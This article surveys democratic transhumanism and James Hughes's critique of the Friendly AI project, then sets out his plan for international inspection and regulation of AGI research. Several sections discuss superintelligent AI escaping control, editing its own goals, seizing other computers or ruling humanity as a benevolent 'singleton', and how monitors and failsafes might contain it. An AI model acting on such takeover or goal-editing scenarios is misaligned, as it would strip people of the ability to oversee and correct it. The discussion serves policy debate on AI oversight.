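# Democratic Public Oversight of AGI Research in Democratic Transhumanism

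## Democratic transhumanism and the Friendly AI project

Democratic transhumanism is a left-of-centre political position that combines support for human enhancement technologies with public regulation, economic redistribution and civil liberties. James Hughes, an American sociologist and bioethicist, coined the term in 2002, according to his *Democratic transhumanism* (2005). He and other writers associated with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank he co-founded, later applied the position to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work a human can. They wanted public oversight of AGI research, in which accountable governments make and enforce rules, research is inspected, and information is open to citizens.

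Others in the same small intellectual community disagreed. Advocates of Friendly AI, a project to design an AGI whose goals stay beneficial to humans as it improves itself, doubted that governments and voters could judge the problem. Libertarian transhumanists expected regulation to do more harm than the technology would.

### The two wings of transhumanism

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind, for instance by living far longer or thinking faster. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier) treats it as a strand of international political thought and follows it from the First World War to the digital age. *Transhumanist politics, 1700 to the near future* (Hughes, 2009) dates the organised movement to the 1990s, when the philosopher Max More's Extropy Institute became its first group. The Extropians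 favoured free markets. Partly in reaction, European transhumanists set up the World Transhumanist Association (later Humanity+) at the end of the decade, which included social democrats as well as free-marketeers. Hughes sees this dispute as continuing an older one within the Enlightenment, between a French tradition that favoured equality and a strong democratic state and an Anglo-American tradition that gave more weight to market freedom.

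Libertarian transhumanism, the wing that More's group began, trusts markets and individual choice and wants little state control of technology. Hughes's accounts of its size differ. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2001) called the movement's politics generally "a militant version" of the libertarianism of affluent American Internet culture. By 2009, Hughes cited polls in which 40 to 50 per cent of transhumanists were on the left and only a quarter were on the economic right. The movement may well have changed that fast, since the World Transhumanist Association drew members from more than 100 countries. But Hughes was a party to the dispute, and he does not explain who ran the polls or how they found their respondents.

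Hughes made his case to the libertarians in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (2002). He conceded that comparing real states with ideal markets proves little, and argued instead from beliefs transhumanists already held. Most of them accepted that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and AI could cause catastrophes, through terrorists, armies or accidental release. The market's usual remedy is to make firms insure against the damage they might do, and Hughes asked what insurance policy covers the accidental destruction of the biosphere. He concluded that only governments could take precautions on that scale, and reported that More himself had moved towards accepting some. He added that a frightened public will demand bans unless somebody offers it believable regulation. He also found it odd that people who want to replace chance with design admire the market for being undesigned.

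For AGI, the argument from catastrophe matters most because people can accept it without supporting the welfare state. A libertarian who thinks a technology could kill everyone has a reason to want it restrained before any harm occurs. The essay mostly assumes that a government could do this competently. The wider programme did not persuade the reviewer of Hughes's book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. The review, "Trans-Human Expressway", accused Hughes of grafting old-fashioned social democracy onto transhumanism, which the reviewer said "isn't necessary".

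### Hughes's definition and programme

Hughes gave his most compact statement of the position to the writer George Dvorsky. In the interview, which the IEET published as *J. Hughes on democratic transhumanism, personhood, and AI* (2012), he defined democratic transhumanism as a combination of socially liberal or libertarian views, economically egalitarian ones (he listed regulation, redistribution and social welfare) and openness to what science could do for human lives and abilities. He had meant the label to mark off most transhumanists, who in his view leaned left, from two other groups: the "highly visible" libertarians of Silicon Valley, and the left-wing "bioconservatives" who opposed enhancement altogether. By then the word "technoprogressive" had largely replaced it. The policies were the same:

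- Public research money should give priority to enhancement, especially anti-ageing therapies. Regulators should make sure that the results are safe, and universal health care should include them.
- Governments should defend the social safety net and create a basic income guarantee, because automation and globalisation will leave many people without work.
- Global catastrophic risks, natural and man-made, require new global programmes of research, regulation and preparedness.
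- The law should protect all self-aware persons, among them great apes, cetaceans, enhanced animals and humans, and machine minds.
- Technoprogressives should build alliances with movements for sustainable development, peace, and civil and political rights.

The third item does not name AI, but Hughes made the connection later in the interview. He told Dvorsky that the most extreme danger from machine intelligence was that a superintelligence might turn out hostile and threaten the survival of all familiar life. Even without such a disaster, he said, automation might eliminate most human labour. That could either bring back something like a feudal order or, with good regulation and a basic income, give everyone leisure.

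Hughes advised designers to avoid "self-willed" machine minds, meaning minds that pursue their own aims. Such a mind might endanger the people it was supposed to serve. It might also be a person, in the sense of a self-aware being with interests it acts on over time, and its makers would then have obligations to it. Hughes found it troubling to create a creature whose desires slavery would thwart, and perhaps worse to create one that desired only to serve. If self-aware machines appeared anyway and posed no catastrophic threat, society would have to decide which of them could become citizens with rights. He thought minds copied from human brains were the more likely candidates. A mind that originated in silicon would more likely be either a tool without a will or a being with which humans could neither communicate nor coexist.

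Hughes has since given up one part of the theory. In 2002 he expected attitudes to technology to form a new political axis, separate from economics and culture. In an interview two decades later with Vilaça, Karasinski and Rueda (2024), *Technological progress, unemployment and universal basic income*, he stood by the agenda of *Citizen Cyborg* but said that no such axis had emerged, because people's views on technology follow their views on gender, religion, nationalism and similar issues. On this view, people who want to build public support for AGI oversight cannot count on a separate constituency formed around technology.

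### The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies

Hughes and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the IEET in 2004 as a US nonprofit. According to its *2024 Progress Report & 2025 Plans* (2024), it set out to fill a gap between "technophobic" critics of enhancement and technophiles whose "anti-regulatory dogmas" ruled out using democratic policy to handle future risks. Its premise is that people are happiest when they have rational control over their lives, that technology and democracy provide different kinds of control, and that more technological power therefore calls for more democracy.

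The IEET has worked mainly by publishing and holding meetings. Its fellows have written op-eds, articles and books, and it issues white papers and a peer-reviewed journal that dates from 1998. The journal, long called the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* and now the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, accepts work on subjects that mainstream journals avoid as too speculative. The IEET has always given more attention to human enhancement than to AGI. It now runs two broad programmes, on enhancement and on artificial intelligence, and much of the AI programme has concerned the future of work.

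Even so, the institute's founders took extinction seriously before it existed. In *Existential Risks*, published in the same journal, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and severely reduce its potential. He listed the ways humanity might suddenly end, roughly in order of how probable he judged them. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a simulation that somebody switches off. As an example, he described a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

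Bostrom also explained why ordinary risk management does not work for such risks. People learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but an existential disaster allows no second trial. This is a particular problem for public oversight because regulators often write rules after an accident has shown what to forbid. The institute still addresses the subject, and in 2025 its journal published a special issue on existential threats that included *Preventing Existential Risks and Other Disasters* (2025).

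### The singularity and the speed of takeoff

These fears rested on an idea from the statistician I. J. Good. He proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then see further improvements to make, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind (Yudkowsky et al., 2010). Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and later writers called it the technological singularity. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use the term for a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form at a symposium in March 1993, where he forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards (Vinge, 1993).

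"Fairly rapidly" does not specify a speed. Writers in this field distinguish a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from human-level to far superhuman in hours or days, from a soft takeoff, in which the same rise takes years. The boundaries vary. *AI takeoff*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, defines a hard takeoff as lasting minutes to months and a soft one as lasting years to decades. The entry also explains that the rise might be slow because the learning algorithm demands more than the hardware can deliver, or because the system needs feedback from the real world, which comes in real time. Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec both preferred a soft takeoff because they thought it would be safer and easier to engineer.

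The speed of takeoff matters a good deal for the politics of AGI. In a soft takeoff, officials have years to notice what is happening, argue about it and pass laws. In a hard takeoff, the only rules and design that count are those in place when the first AGI starts improving itself. Someone who expects a hard takeoff will naturally care more about the AGI's designers than about the legislature.

### Friendly AI

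That was broadly the outlook of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and of its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Friendly AI project developed among transhumanists, and the institute announced a draft of the project's main text on the Extropians' mailing list in April 2001. *What is Friendly AI?*, a short introduction published that May, defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity.

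Yudkowsky (2001) published the book-length version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, that June. He thought it possible that AIs would improve enormously past the human level, and very quickly by human standards, because they could rewrite themselves, add hardware, and run on transistors much faster than neurons. He therefore argued that a safeguard must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or holding false beliefs, since such a safeguard would work for a while and then fail utterly. He also argued that designers should not count on restraining the AI by force, and should instead build it to have the right goals.

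Yudkowsky did not think a list of commands could make an AI Friendly, because a Friendly AI has to work out the friendly action in situations its programmers never foresaw. Ideally, it would do so even when all of its programmers are wrong about the answer. His example is an imaginary planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight in the legislature over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer deaths, so a Friendly traffic controller would direct cars to whichever side has fewer accidents. The example makes politics look like a disagreement over facts that a good enough mind could settle, but it works because the factions share a goal, and in many real disputes the sides do not.

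In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky returned to the question of what Friendliness should aim at. He proposed that designers have a first AI work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The AI would act where those wishes converge, rather than on particular values the designers had written in. This scheme would take everyone's extrapolated wishes into account, but people would not vote on what the AI does.

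Hughes and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their later exchanges might suggest, since both believed that a machine mind could end human life. Yudkowsky used nearly the same example as Bostrom, an AI that converts the solar system into computing equipment to solve the Riemann Hypothesis. But Hughes wanted designers to avoid machines with a will of their own, while Yudkowsky expected powerful machines to pursue goals in any case and wanted to get the goals right. Hughes also looked to governments, whereas the table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI* puts a minus sign beside regulation and a plus sign beside "selective support".

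It also puts a minus sign beside relinquishment, the computer scientist Bill Joy's 2000 proposal in *Wired* to give up research on the most dangerous technologies. Joy's proposal was in the background of the whole debate. In *Open the Future*, Cascio (2004) recalls debating him that April, when Joy wanted a top-down international regime for AI and nanotechnology and drew explicit parallels with nuclear weapons. Hughes, Yudkowsky and the libertarians all rejected a general renunciation, so they argued about how to go ahead.

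### AGI research then and now

In the 2000s there was little AGI research to oversee. A few small groups and companies pursued general intelligence with little money. The Singularity Institute, a public charity, asked its readers for donations. *Creating Friendly AI* printed an endorsement from Ben Goertzel, the chief technology officer of a company called Webmind, who was also trying to build a thinking machine. Research on the dangers was equally marginal. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* credits its researchers with being among the first to bring superintelligent AI into academic journals. No government had a law aimed at AGI. When Hughes proposed regulating AGI research at the Singularity Summit in 2007, most officials had never heard of it.

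Today a few companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable AI models in very large data centres. Leading AI laboratories and government agencies now pursue topics that once struggled "at the margins of a single philosophy department", according to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute, which shut in April 2024.

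## Why Hughes would not leave AGI to a small trusted team

Hughes took his doubts about Friendly AI to the people working on it when he spoke at the Singularity Institute's Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 8 September 2007. The IEET later published the talk as *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007). He began with what he and his audience agreed on, that AGI was likely and probably very dangerous. He had done no calculations of its likelihood, and admitted that many people, himself included, believed in it "for not entirely rational reasons". He thought a powerful machine could magnify the malice or stupidity of whoever controlled it, and a self-willed one might develop aims contrary to theirs. He called Friendly AI "a good project", but expected it mainly to teach people how to make friendly human beings.

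Hughes still had four objections to Friendly AI. He thought an AI might be too alien to share human ethics, and that it might not keep the goals its designers gave it. He also suspected the designers of a religious sort of hope and of expecting far too much from a handful of programmers. These objections make it hard to justify letting a small group decide alone that it has built a Friendly AI, though they don't prove that nobody can build one.

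### A mind too alien to share human ethics

Hughes expected a machine mind to be at least as hard to communicate with as his family's gecko. They had fed it every day for about ten years, and by his account he shared 60 per cent of his DNA with it, yet he had never felt that he was communicating with it. To the gecko, he might as well have been a tree. A machine mind would share none of that evolutionary history. Even an attempt to copy the brain's design might produce something with a different sense of time, to which people would seem motionless. If it tried to talk to the most intelligent thing it could find on Earth, it might choose the New York Stock Exchange or the bacteria in our gut.

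People understand one another's moral words partly because they have similar brains, bodies and childhoods. A team that trains a machine to avoid harm is relying on its concept of harm to roughly match theirs. If the machine has almost nothing in common with them, they cannot assume the concepts match, and they may not discover a mismatch until the machine faces a situation they never tested.

The gecko is weak evidence because nobody designed it to understand people and it is not very bright. A superintelligent machine might understand humans better than they understand each other and still not care about them, so a Friendly AI designer has to worry about whether it cares. Yudkowsky agreed with Hughes here, since he did not expect a machine to be kind by default. In his abstract, Hughes asked developers to aim for machines that could recognise human sentience and perhaps feel empathy for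 it, which is close to what the Singularity Institute wanted.

The objection makes Friendly AI harder but doesn't refute it. It is also a problem for Hughes, because a government inspector would understand an alien mind no better than its programmers do. At full strength, it is a reason not to build self-willed machines at all, as he later advised Dvorsky. Today's most capable systems learn from vast amounts of human writing and are far easier to talk to than a gecko. That weakens the part of the objection about communication, but a system can discuss ethics fluently without acting on what it says.

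Hughes also worried about which ethics a designer would choose. Another speaker, Wendell Wallach, had discussed programming computers with utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total consequences, or with deontology, which holds people to duties whatever the consequences. Hughes replied with the trolley problem. About 90 per cent of people say they would press a button to divert a train from five children towards one person, but about 90 per cent would refuse to push a fat man off a bridge to stop it. Hughes could imagine wanting a perfectly utilitarian computer as a soldier, but he would not want to stand next to one on a bridge, because it would push a person off to save the five.

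Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would not give a machine one simple code or require programmers to choose its values. But somebody must still choose the procedure, including how to extrapolate people's wishes and what to do where they conflict. The train puzzle suggests that small differences in how a designer frames a question could greatly change the answer, and the people who will live with that answer have some claim to be consulted.

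### Goals that drift

Hughes also argued that motivations can drift and can be edited. He illustrated this with a cartoon in which a robot welcomes human guests to its annual "Meat and Greet" and swears, on Wikipedia's entry for "Honor", not to kill anyone today. It then excuses itself to check on the potatoes and edits the entry. Hughes expected computers to be able to edit their moral intuitions. People find this difficult, although he thought that liberals had learned to ignore their intuitions about spiritual pollution and hierarchy.

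The Friendly AI scenario makes this worse because the machine is supposed to improve itself by rewriting itself, and it can rewrite its goals too. The designers can examine the version they built, but they cannot examine the thousandth version in the same way because a much cleverer machine will have written it.

Friendly AI advocates have a good answer. A mind judges any proposed change by its current goals, so a machine that wants people to do well has a reason to refuse a change that would end that desire, much as a parent would refuse a pill that ended their love for their children. The robot in the cartoon presumably meant to eat the guests all along, and only its promise could be edited, so its goals did not drift and the cartoon does not challenge this answer. The cartoon illustrates that an external rule will not restrain a machine with bad goals, and Yudkowsky had made much the same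 point in 2001.

But the answer covers only changes that the machine understands and chooses. A rewrite may have side effects the machine did not foresee, or an outsider may tamper with it. The owners might also edit a Friendly AI for profit or on somebody's orders. After the machine starts work, someone therefore has to keep checking both it and the people who can alter it. This argument assumes there is time to inspect. Hughes made fun of people who expected AIs to "bootstrap themselves into godhood in 3.5 seconds", but then allowed that they might be right, in which case people would have to talk about how to prevent it, though he did not say how they could.

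Hughes also disliked the idea of shackling a machine to human interests, which he compared to forcing racists through re-education. He wanted machine minds to have "cognitive self-possession" while living in a society with limits. A mind with the freedom he thought machines might deserve could presumably change its goals, which is close to the danger he was warning about. His solution was to have society license or restrict the most dangerous capacities instead of trying to fix every motive in advance.

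### Hope that looks like religion

The Singularitarians expected a technological singularity and wanted to bring it about. They conceded that it might end in catastrophe but still wanted to proceed as fast as possible. When Hughes pointed out the inconsistency, they told him that they would make the AI Friendly. Hughes had studied religious and political history, and to him this sounded like faith in a redeemer who would come out of the box and provide for everyone.

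In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), Hughes defines millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced by a perfect one. He finds it among medieval peasants, Chinese rebels who followed men claiming to be the next Buddha, and Marxists awaiting a workers' paradise. It can distort people's judgement by making them too optimistic, too pessimistic, fatalistic or messianic. Fatalists think that nothing anyone does will affect the outcome. Messianists think that a particular person, group or project has a unique part in bringing about the good ending.

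In Hughes's view, all four biases lead people to underrate politics. Messianists, he writes, want the public to approve of their mission but are not interested in winning support for a policy. People who find politics too slow may also become more willing to accept an authoritarian leader who promises quick results.

Hughes did not want to stamp out fear of catastrophe, because it can be useful. In the late 1990s many people feared that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem, and the date passed with little disruption. Many analysts credit the preparations, although Hughes notes that their necessity remains controversial. He contrasts this with American policy on biological weapons after the attacks of September 2001, when he thinks apocalyptic fear arguably moved money towards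 unlikely terrorist attacks and away from likelier pandemics. Fear of AGI could also help or harm, depending on how institutions respond to it.

Hughes acknowledges, however, that the charge of bias is limited as an argument against Friendly AI. He says he is not assessing the evidence for catastrophic risks, and that a realistic assessment may justify great optimism or great pessimism. Fear was entirely warranted during the Cuban missile crisis, and a few individuals do have a unique role in history, so a project could show every symptom of messianism and still be right.

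When Hughes described the extropians' belief in the Singularity as a form of "millennial apocalyptic", Yudkowsky (2002) objected in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, a mailing-list message, that the term was prejudicial and its use unjustified. He had a point, because it is easy to dismiss a forecast because of who believes it. Yudkowsky's chapter on bias, which directly follows Hughes's in the 2008 book, draws on laboratory experiments, such as those showing that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. Hughes relies on historical resemblance and did not try to measure whether Singularitarians reason worse than other people.

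His portrait also fits the inventor Ray Kurzweil better than it fits Yudkowsky. Kurzweil forecasts the Singularity for 2045, and Hughes calls him "uniformly utopian", while Yudkowsky thought that a carelessly built AI would probably be a disaster. Hughes can fairly say that members of the Friendly AI project believed a great deal depended on them. People who believe this are badly placed to notice their own mistakes, or to stop when the evidence turns against them. Hughes recommended a kind of "historically informed cognitive therapy", in which people question their own reactions, but reviewers with no stake in the project would probably question those reactions better.

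### "Three guys in their shorts"

At the Summit, Hughes used nuclear war to distinguish reasonable fear from the millennialist kind. He thought a person who is certain it will happen has a psychological problem, while a person who worries about it and works for arms control, diplomacy and international policing is engaging seriously with the risk. He considered it magical thinking to believe that "three guys in their shorts in some AI computer lab" would solve all the world's problems, and he preferred what he called a collective kind of intelligence.

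Hughes told the audience that, as a sociologist, he regarded organisations as greater-than-human intelligences with memories and intentions, even if some were only at the level of a cockroach. On that view, a society in which many institutions check one another can notice errors that a small group would miss, especially if the group's members chose each other because they agree. If the small group makes a mistake, nobody outside it has the authority to overrule it.

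Hughes also doubted that the danger would come from a laboratory. His example was the Storm Worm, which was in the news that week. It had taken over as many as two million computers, and the network they formed could detect security researchers studying it and flood their machines with traffic. Hughes feared that programs like this might evolve on the internet into something harmful without becoming as intelligent as a person. Even if a team made its own AI perfectly Friendly, that would not stop these programs unless the AI then took control of everyone else's computers.

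That possibility is the best reply to Hughes, since the advocates did expect the first superintelligence to be powerful enough to deal with later ones. If they were right, three people in a laboratory might be enough. Hughes's argument leaves open that a small team could succeed, but it shows that relying on one as the only plan is reckless, because everyone else would have to take the team's word that its design was sound. The companies that now lead AI research employ many more than three people, but a large private staff can still be the only judge of its own work.

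### Enlightened despots and benevolent machines

In *Problems of Transhumanism: Liberal Democracy vs. Technocratic Absolutism* (2010), Hughes considers the case where a small trusted team succeeds, and compares government by a Friendly AI to the eighteenth-century idea of the enlightened despot.

According to Hughes, Enlightenment thinkers never agreed on democracy. One tradition, which he associates with John Stuart Mill, held that free individuals know their own interests best. But Voltaire said he would rather obey one lion than 200 rats of his own species, and many philosophers placed their hopes in reforming monarchs such as Frederick II of Prussia and Joseph II of Austria, because persuading one king to be rational seemed easier than persuading a whole population. They justified this by arguing that rulers and their advisers understood what the people needed better than the people did.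 Hughes traces the same reasoning through colonialism and the modernising dictatorships of later centuries.

Hughes found a good deal of doubt about democracy among transhumanists. When the World Transhumanist Association asked its members in 2005 and 2007 whether multi-party democracies with civil liberties were the best existing political order, a third of respondents did not say yes. On AGI, Hughes held that Yudkowsky wanted humanity to hand its affairs to a superintelligence that would work out what everyone really wanted. He quoted Yudkowsky on people who disagree with the result: "Imagine the silliness of arguing with your own extrapolated volition." Hughes likened this to the Marxist-Leninist party's claim to know the workers' true interests and its dismissal of their disagreement as "false consciousness".

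The two justifications follow nearly the same steps. The first premise is that ordinary people misjudge their own interests. The second is that there is a ruler who sees those interests clearly and has no selfish reason to betray them. The conclusion is that people will do better under this ruler than if they governed themselves, and that anyone who objects is mistaken.

Hughes quotes a counterargument from Michael Anissimov, a writer defending Yudkowsky's proposal. Anissimov argued in 2007 that power corrupts humans because evolution made them reward allies and punish enemies. An AI need not have this weakness, since engineers could build it without selfish motives. If that is true, we can learn little from the history of kings about how a well-made machine would behave. Hughes's essay does not really answer this argument. He calls the proposal totalitarian but does not show that a machine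 would abuse its power.

The comparison is stronger for the people being ruled. They cannot check for themselves that the machine understands their interests, and if it doesn't, they cannot remove it or wait for it to die, as they could with a king. Anissimov's defence also covers only the machine. The people who would choose its design and decide when to switch it on have all the evolved motives he describes. A benevolent machine may be possible in principle, but the public would still have good reason to want control over the people making it.

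Hughes did not object to concentrated power as such. He was gentler with Bostrom, who had argued that the world might need a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the highest level, to prevent wars and dangerous competition. Bostrom left open whether it would be a democratic world government or a machine, but Hughes distinguished between singletons based on whether they were accountable to people.

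In January 2010, Hughes admitted that democracy was hard to love. Health care reform had just stalled in the United States, though Congress would pass it two months later. Climate negotiations had collapsed, and international bodies had failed to stop genocide or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He still supported democracy because he expected technology to improve it. He thought that cognitive enhancement, helpful AI and electronic communication would make ordinary citizens better at knowing and pursuing their own interests, and that technoprogressives could win majorities. This forecast is rather optimistic for a critic of millennialism, but voters can abandon the plan if it goes badly.

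### Rubin's and Carrico's criticisms

The philosopher Russell Blackford, in a blog post headed *James Hughes* (2011), called the essay important but "a bit inconclusive". The political scientist Charles Rubin was harsher in *The New Atlantis*, arguing that Hughes had misread the history. Liberal thinkers had praised enlightened despots because despots had the power to make reforms, and those reforms then made despotism harder to sustain. In Rubin's view, rule by a superintelligence would be universal and permanent by design, and nothing would undermine it.

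Rubin's larger complaint was that Hughes valued democracy mainly as a convenient stage on the way to a posthuman future. He quoted Alexis de Tocqueville's warning about a mild, all-providing power that relieves citizens of the trouble of thinking and keeps them in permanent childhood, and suggested many transhumanists would welcome such a power. Hughes had written that he too "would be tempted" by enlightened despotism if he could convince himself it was the only way forward. Rubin thought he sounded almost eager to be convinced.

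Kyle Munkittrick, another transhumanist writer, protested in the comments that Hughes had called on defenders of liberal democracy to marshal their arguments, which someone who wanted to be ruled by a techno-despot would hardly do. Adam Keiper replied for the journal that readers look to a last paragraph for an author's deepest convictions. Munkittrick's argument is more convincing, since Hughes was describing a belief he did not hold. Hughes also did not value democracy only for its results. In the same essay he calls cognitive liberty and bodily autonomy core values that neither companies nor states should lightly override.

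Yet Rubin did find a gap: Hughes defends democracy largely by its results, so he must say what he would do if a machine seemed likely to produce better ones. His strongest answer is in his Summit talk, not in the essay. If a machine mind may be too alien to read, and its goals can change after its makers have approved it, then citizens could never be sure enough of its benevolence to make an irreversible transfer of power sensible. This reason for refusing does not depend on how well Congress is doing.

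Rubin and Hughes also disagreed, in *The New Atlantis*, about whether a person can defend Enlightenment values while treating them as products of their time. Hughes, commenting on a different essay, said that people could if they understood how complicated the values were. Rubin objected that Enlightenment thinkers had presented their values as simply true. People can support public oversight of AGI without settling this question, because those with very different philosophies can agree that they want to be able to dismiss whoever is in charge.

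Dale Carrico, who taught and wrote about the politics of technology, attacked transhumanism from the left. He counted Hughes among his "friends and colleagues" in *Democracy at the Transhumapalooza* (Carrico, 2007), but thought that the movement was bad for democracy whatever its members intended. In *The Anti-Democratizing Politics of Superlativity* (Carrico, 2008) he listed six tendencies in transhumanist and Singularitarian talk. He argued that constant warnings about existential risk and accelerating change supply excuses for bypassing democratic politics, and that enthusiasts treat majority opinion as ignorant and conclude that technical experts must decide. The other tendencies include alarm about security, which helps to justify military research, and a business vocabulary of innovation and competitiveness that passes for neutral. He added that some participants sincerely believe in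 democracy.

One commenter replied that people can misuse any warning in this way, including warnings about global warming or nuclear weapons. That is true, though Carrico had said he was not denying that real risks exist. Other readers asked him for names and examples, a demand he found frustrating but conceded had "a certain undeniable force". Hughes's survey later gave him some of the evidence he lacked, though two thirds of the members who answered did endorse democracy. More recently, Alexander Thomas's *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* has traced authoritarian techno-utopian ideologies, and their growing connections to power, back to early transhumanism.

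Hughes had explained years earlier why he stayed in the movement. In a mailing-list reply to the transhumanist Anders Sandberg (Hughes, 2002), he wrote that transhumanists with liberal democratic values should organise so that those values shaped the movement's most visible expressions. His criticism of Friendly AI at the Singularity Institute's own conference was an example, and an outsider would probably not have got the same hearing. But part of Carrico's charge still applies to him. As a next step, Hughes urged the Summit audience to talk to cybersecurity specialists and the officials who negotiate export controls. Those officials answer to elected governments, at least in democracies, but these would still be conversations among experts, and Hughes said much less about how ordinary voters would join them.

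## The public regulation that Hughes proposed

In August 2007, weeks before he spoke at the Summit, Hughes published a plan for the public control he thought AGI needed. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) is a chapter in a book on the ethics of nanotechnology. It covers genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI together, as Joy had done, because all three might produce things that copy themselves and spread beyond anyone's control. Hughes thought hostile machines were the most speculative of these dangers, but that even a small chance of such a large catastrophe deserved a serious response.

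### Why he rejected a ban

Hughes expected governments to refuse the relinquishment that Joy proposed, because the technologies have beneficial as well as destructive uses. After the Second World War, peace campaigners asked governments to renounce nuclear weapons, but the nuclear-armed states kept their bombs, and the growth of nuclear energy made a general ban on the technology even less likely. In 1957 the United Nations instead created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), mainly to keep nuclear energy safe. From 1970 the agency increasingly investigated states that might be using power stations as cover for weapons programmes.

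A ban would also stop people from preparing defences. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. A country that had given up all work on smallpox or anthrax would have had no way to develop vaccines against such weapons. Hughes also argued that new technology might protect people from pandemics, climate change or asteroids, so over several decades giving it up might be more dangerous than continuing to develop it.

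The argument about defence is harder to apply to AI than the argument about benefits. A smallpox vaccine does not cause smallpox, but an AI strong enough to stop a hostile AI might be just as dangerous. Hughes raised this problem himself at the Summit. An international police force watching for rogue programs would probably need AI of its own, and he compared the officers to a soldier trying to control an elephant on a battlefield. He conceded that people might not be able to build strong enough security systems. His best suggestion was to enhance human intelligence and keep human minds inside the systems that controlled the machines.

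### What arms control taught him

Hughes welcomed codes of ethics and self-regulation by scientists and firms as first steps that would provide more time, but they bind only those who choose to follow them. A single state's rules apply only within its borders, and often not to everyone there. In 2004 the US government set up a board to advise on biological research that terrorists might use, but the measures applied only to facilities with federal funding, so private and foreign companies could carry on as before.

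International agreements had not done much better. Neither the United States nor Russia would accept inspections "anytime, anywhere" of its nuclear facilities in the arms treaties of the early 1990s. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no means of investigation or enforcement. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a proposal to add spot checks, because it wanted to protect the commercial secrets of biotechnology firms and the secrecy of American biodefence research. (Hughes writes that the United States withdrew from the convention, but it remained a party and rejected the inspection protocol.) Iraq, Iran and North Korea had all resisted inspectors, and the United Nations could not put enough pressure on them to make them cooperate. Hughes considered agencies like the IAEA the only progress anyone had made, and he called that progress slight.

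Hughes concluded that the new technologies needed something much stronger. His evidence shows that weak agreements fail, but it also suggests that governments would resist his plan. He had dismissed Joy's ban because powerful states thought it was against their interests and no world body could enforce it. An inspection agency faces the same two obstacles. Hughes could reply that regulation restricts states less than a ban, since they keep the benefits of the technology. But in 2001 the United States rejected inspection of work that it would have been free to continue.

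Hughes admitted that his plan might sound as quixotic as Joy's, but he pointed out that few experts had foreseen the collapse of the Soviet Union. This is a reason to keep an open mind about political change, but it does not make this particular change more likely.

### The parts of the scheme

Hughes's plan centres on international agreements that would create agencies with the power to inspect laboratories and verify compliance, within countries as well as across borders. Breaches would trigger penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. Hughes found a partial precedent in intellectual property law, where trade agreements require states to stop their own firms from violating foreign copyrights and patents or face sanctions. Governments had already accepted this kind of obligation for the sake of commerce, although they resisted it for weapons.

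Site visits would not be enough, because researchers can do dangerous biological work in laboratories far smaller than a nuclear plant. For AI, Hughes thought the idea of a "facility" was "completely irrelevant", and he wanted monitoring throughout the world's computer networks. The public and private groups that already tracked and fought computer viruses would work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to watch for self-willed software. He wanted something like the World Health Organization's outbreak network, which tries to spot new diseases quickly so that doctors can respond. At the Summit he asked for countermeasures as well as detectors, and said these might or might not be machine minds themselves.

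Laboratories would follow common safety standards, keep records, account for dangerous materials, and train and vet their staff. Hughes cited the biologist George Church's proposal for regulating machines that synthesise DNA. Manufacturers would fit them with electronic locators, program them to refuse to make dangerous pathogens, sell them only to approved laboratories and register them with an international authority. Intelligence monitoring of scientific publications would identify researchers whose work might lead to new threats. For some kinds of research, national and transnational authorities would review papers before publication and remove dangerous details. Hughes noted that Joy and Kurzweil, who rarely agreed, had jointly condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza genome in 2005.

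Hughes also wanted public money for safer designs and for defences, because no company can expect to profit from preventing a hypothetical apocalypse. The American Bioshield programme had set aside billions of dollars for vaccines and treatments against biological weapons, but drug companies stayed away because governments would be their main customers. For AI, public money might pay for failsafes. Hughes expected a moral code written into a learning machine to work about as well as moral education works on people, but he thought engineers might still design secure constraints that would take effect if the machine began to act on its own will.

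Firms that profit from a risky technology would help fund safety research through a special tax. Hughes cited the Price-Anderson Act of the 1950s as a warning because it gave the nuclear industry half a billion dollars of public accident insurance without ensuring that the industry could manage its long-term waste. He did not suggest a rate for the tax or name a body to collect it. Years later, he told Vilaça and colleagues that he doubted the wisdom of taxing firms that automate jobs, and asked whether anyone would have wanted to tax plough-makers for displacing farmers. His doubts about that tax need not apply to a levy for safety research.

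Hughes expected "techno-libertarians" to see his proposals as little better than a ban, and replied that most twentieth-century innovation came from large laboratories working under regulation.

### Open societies and secret papers

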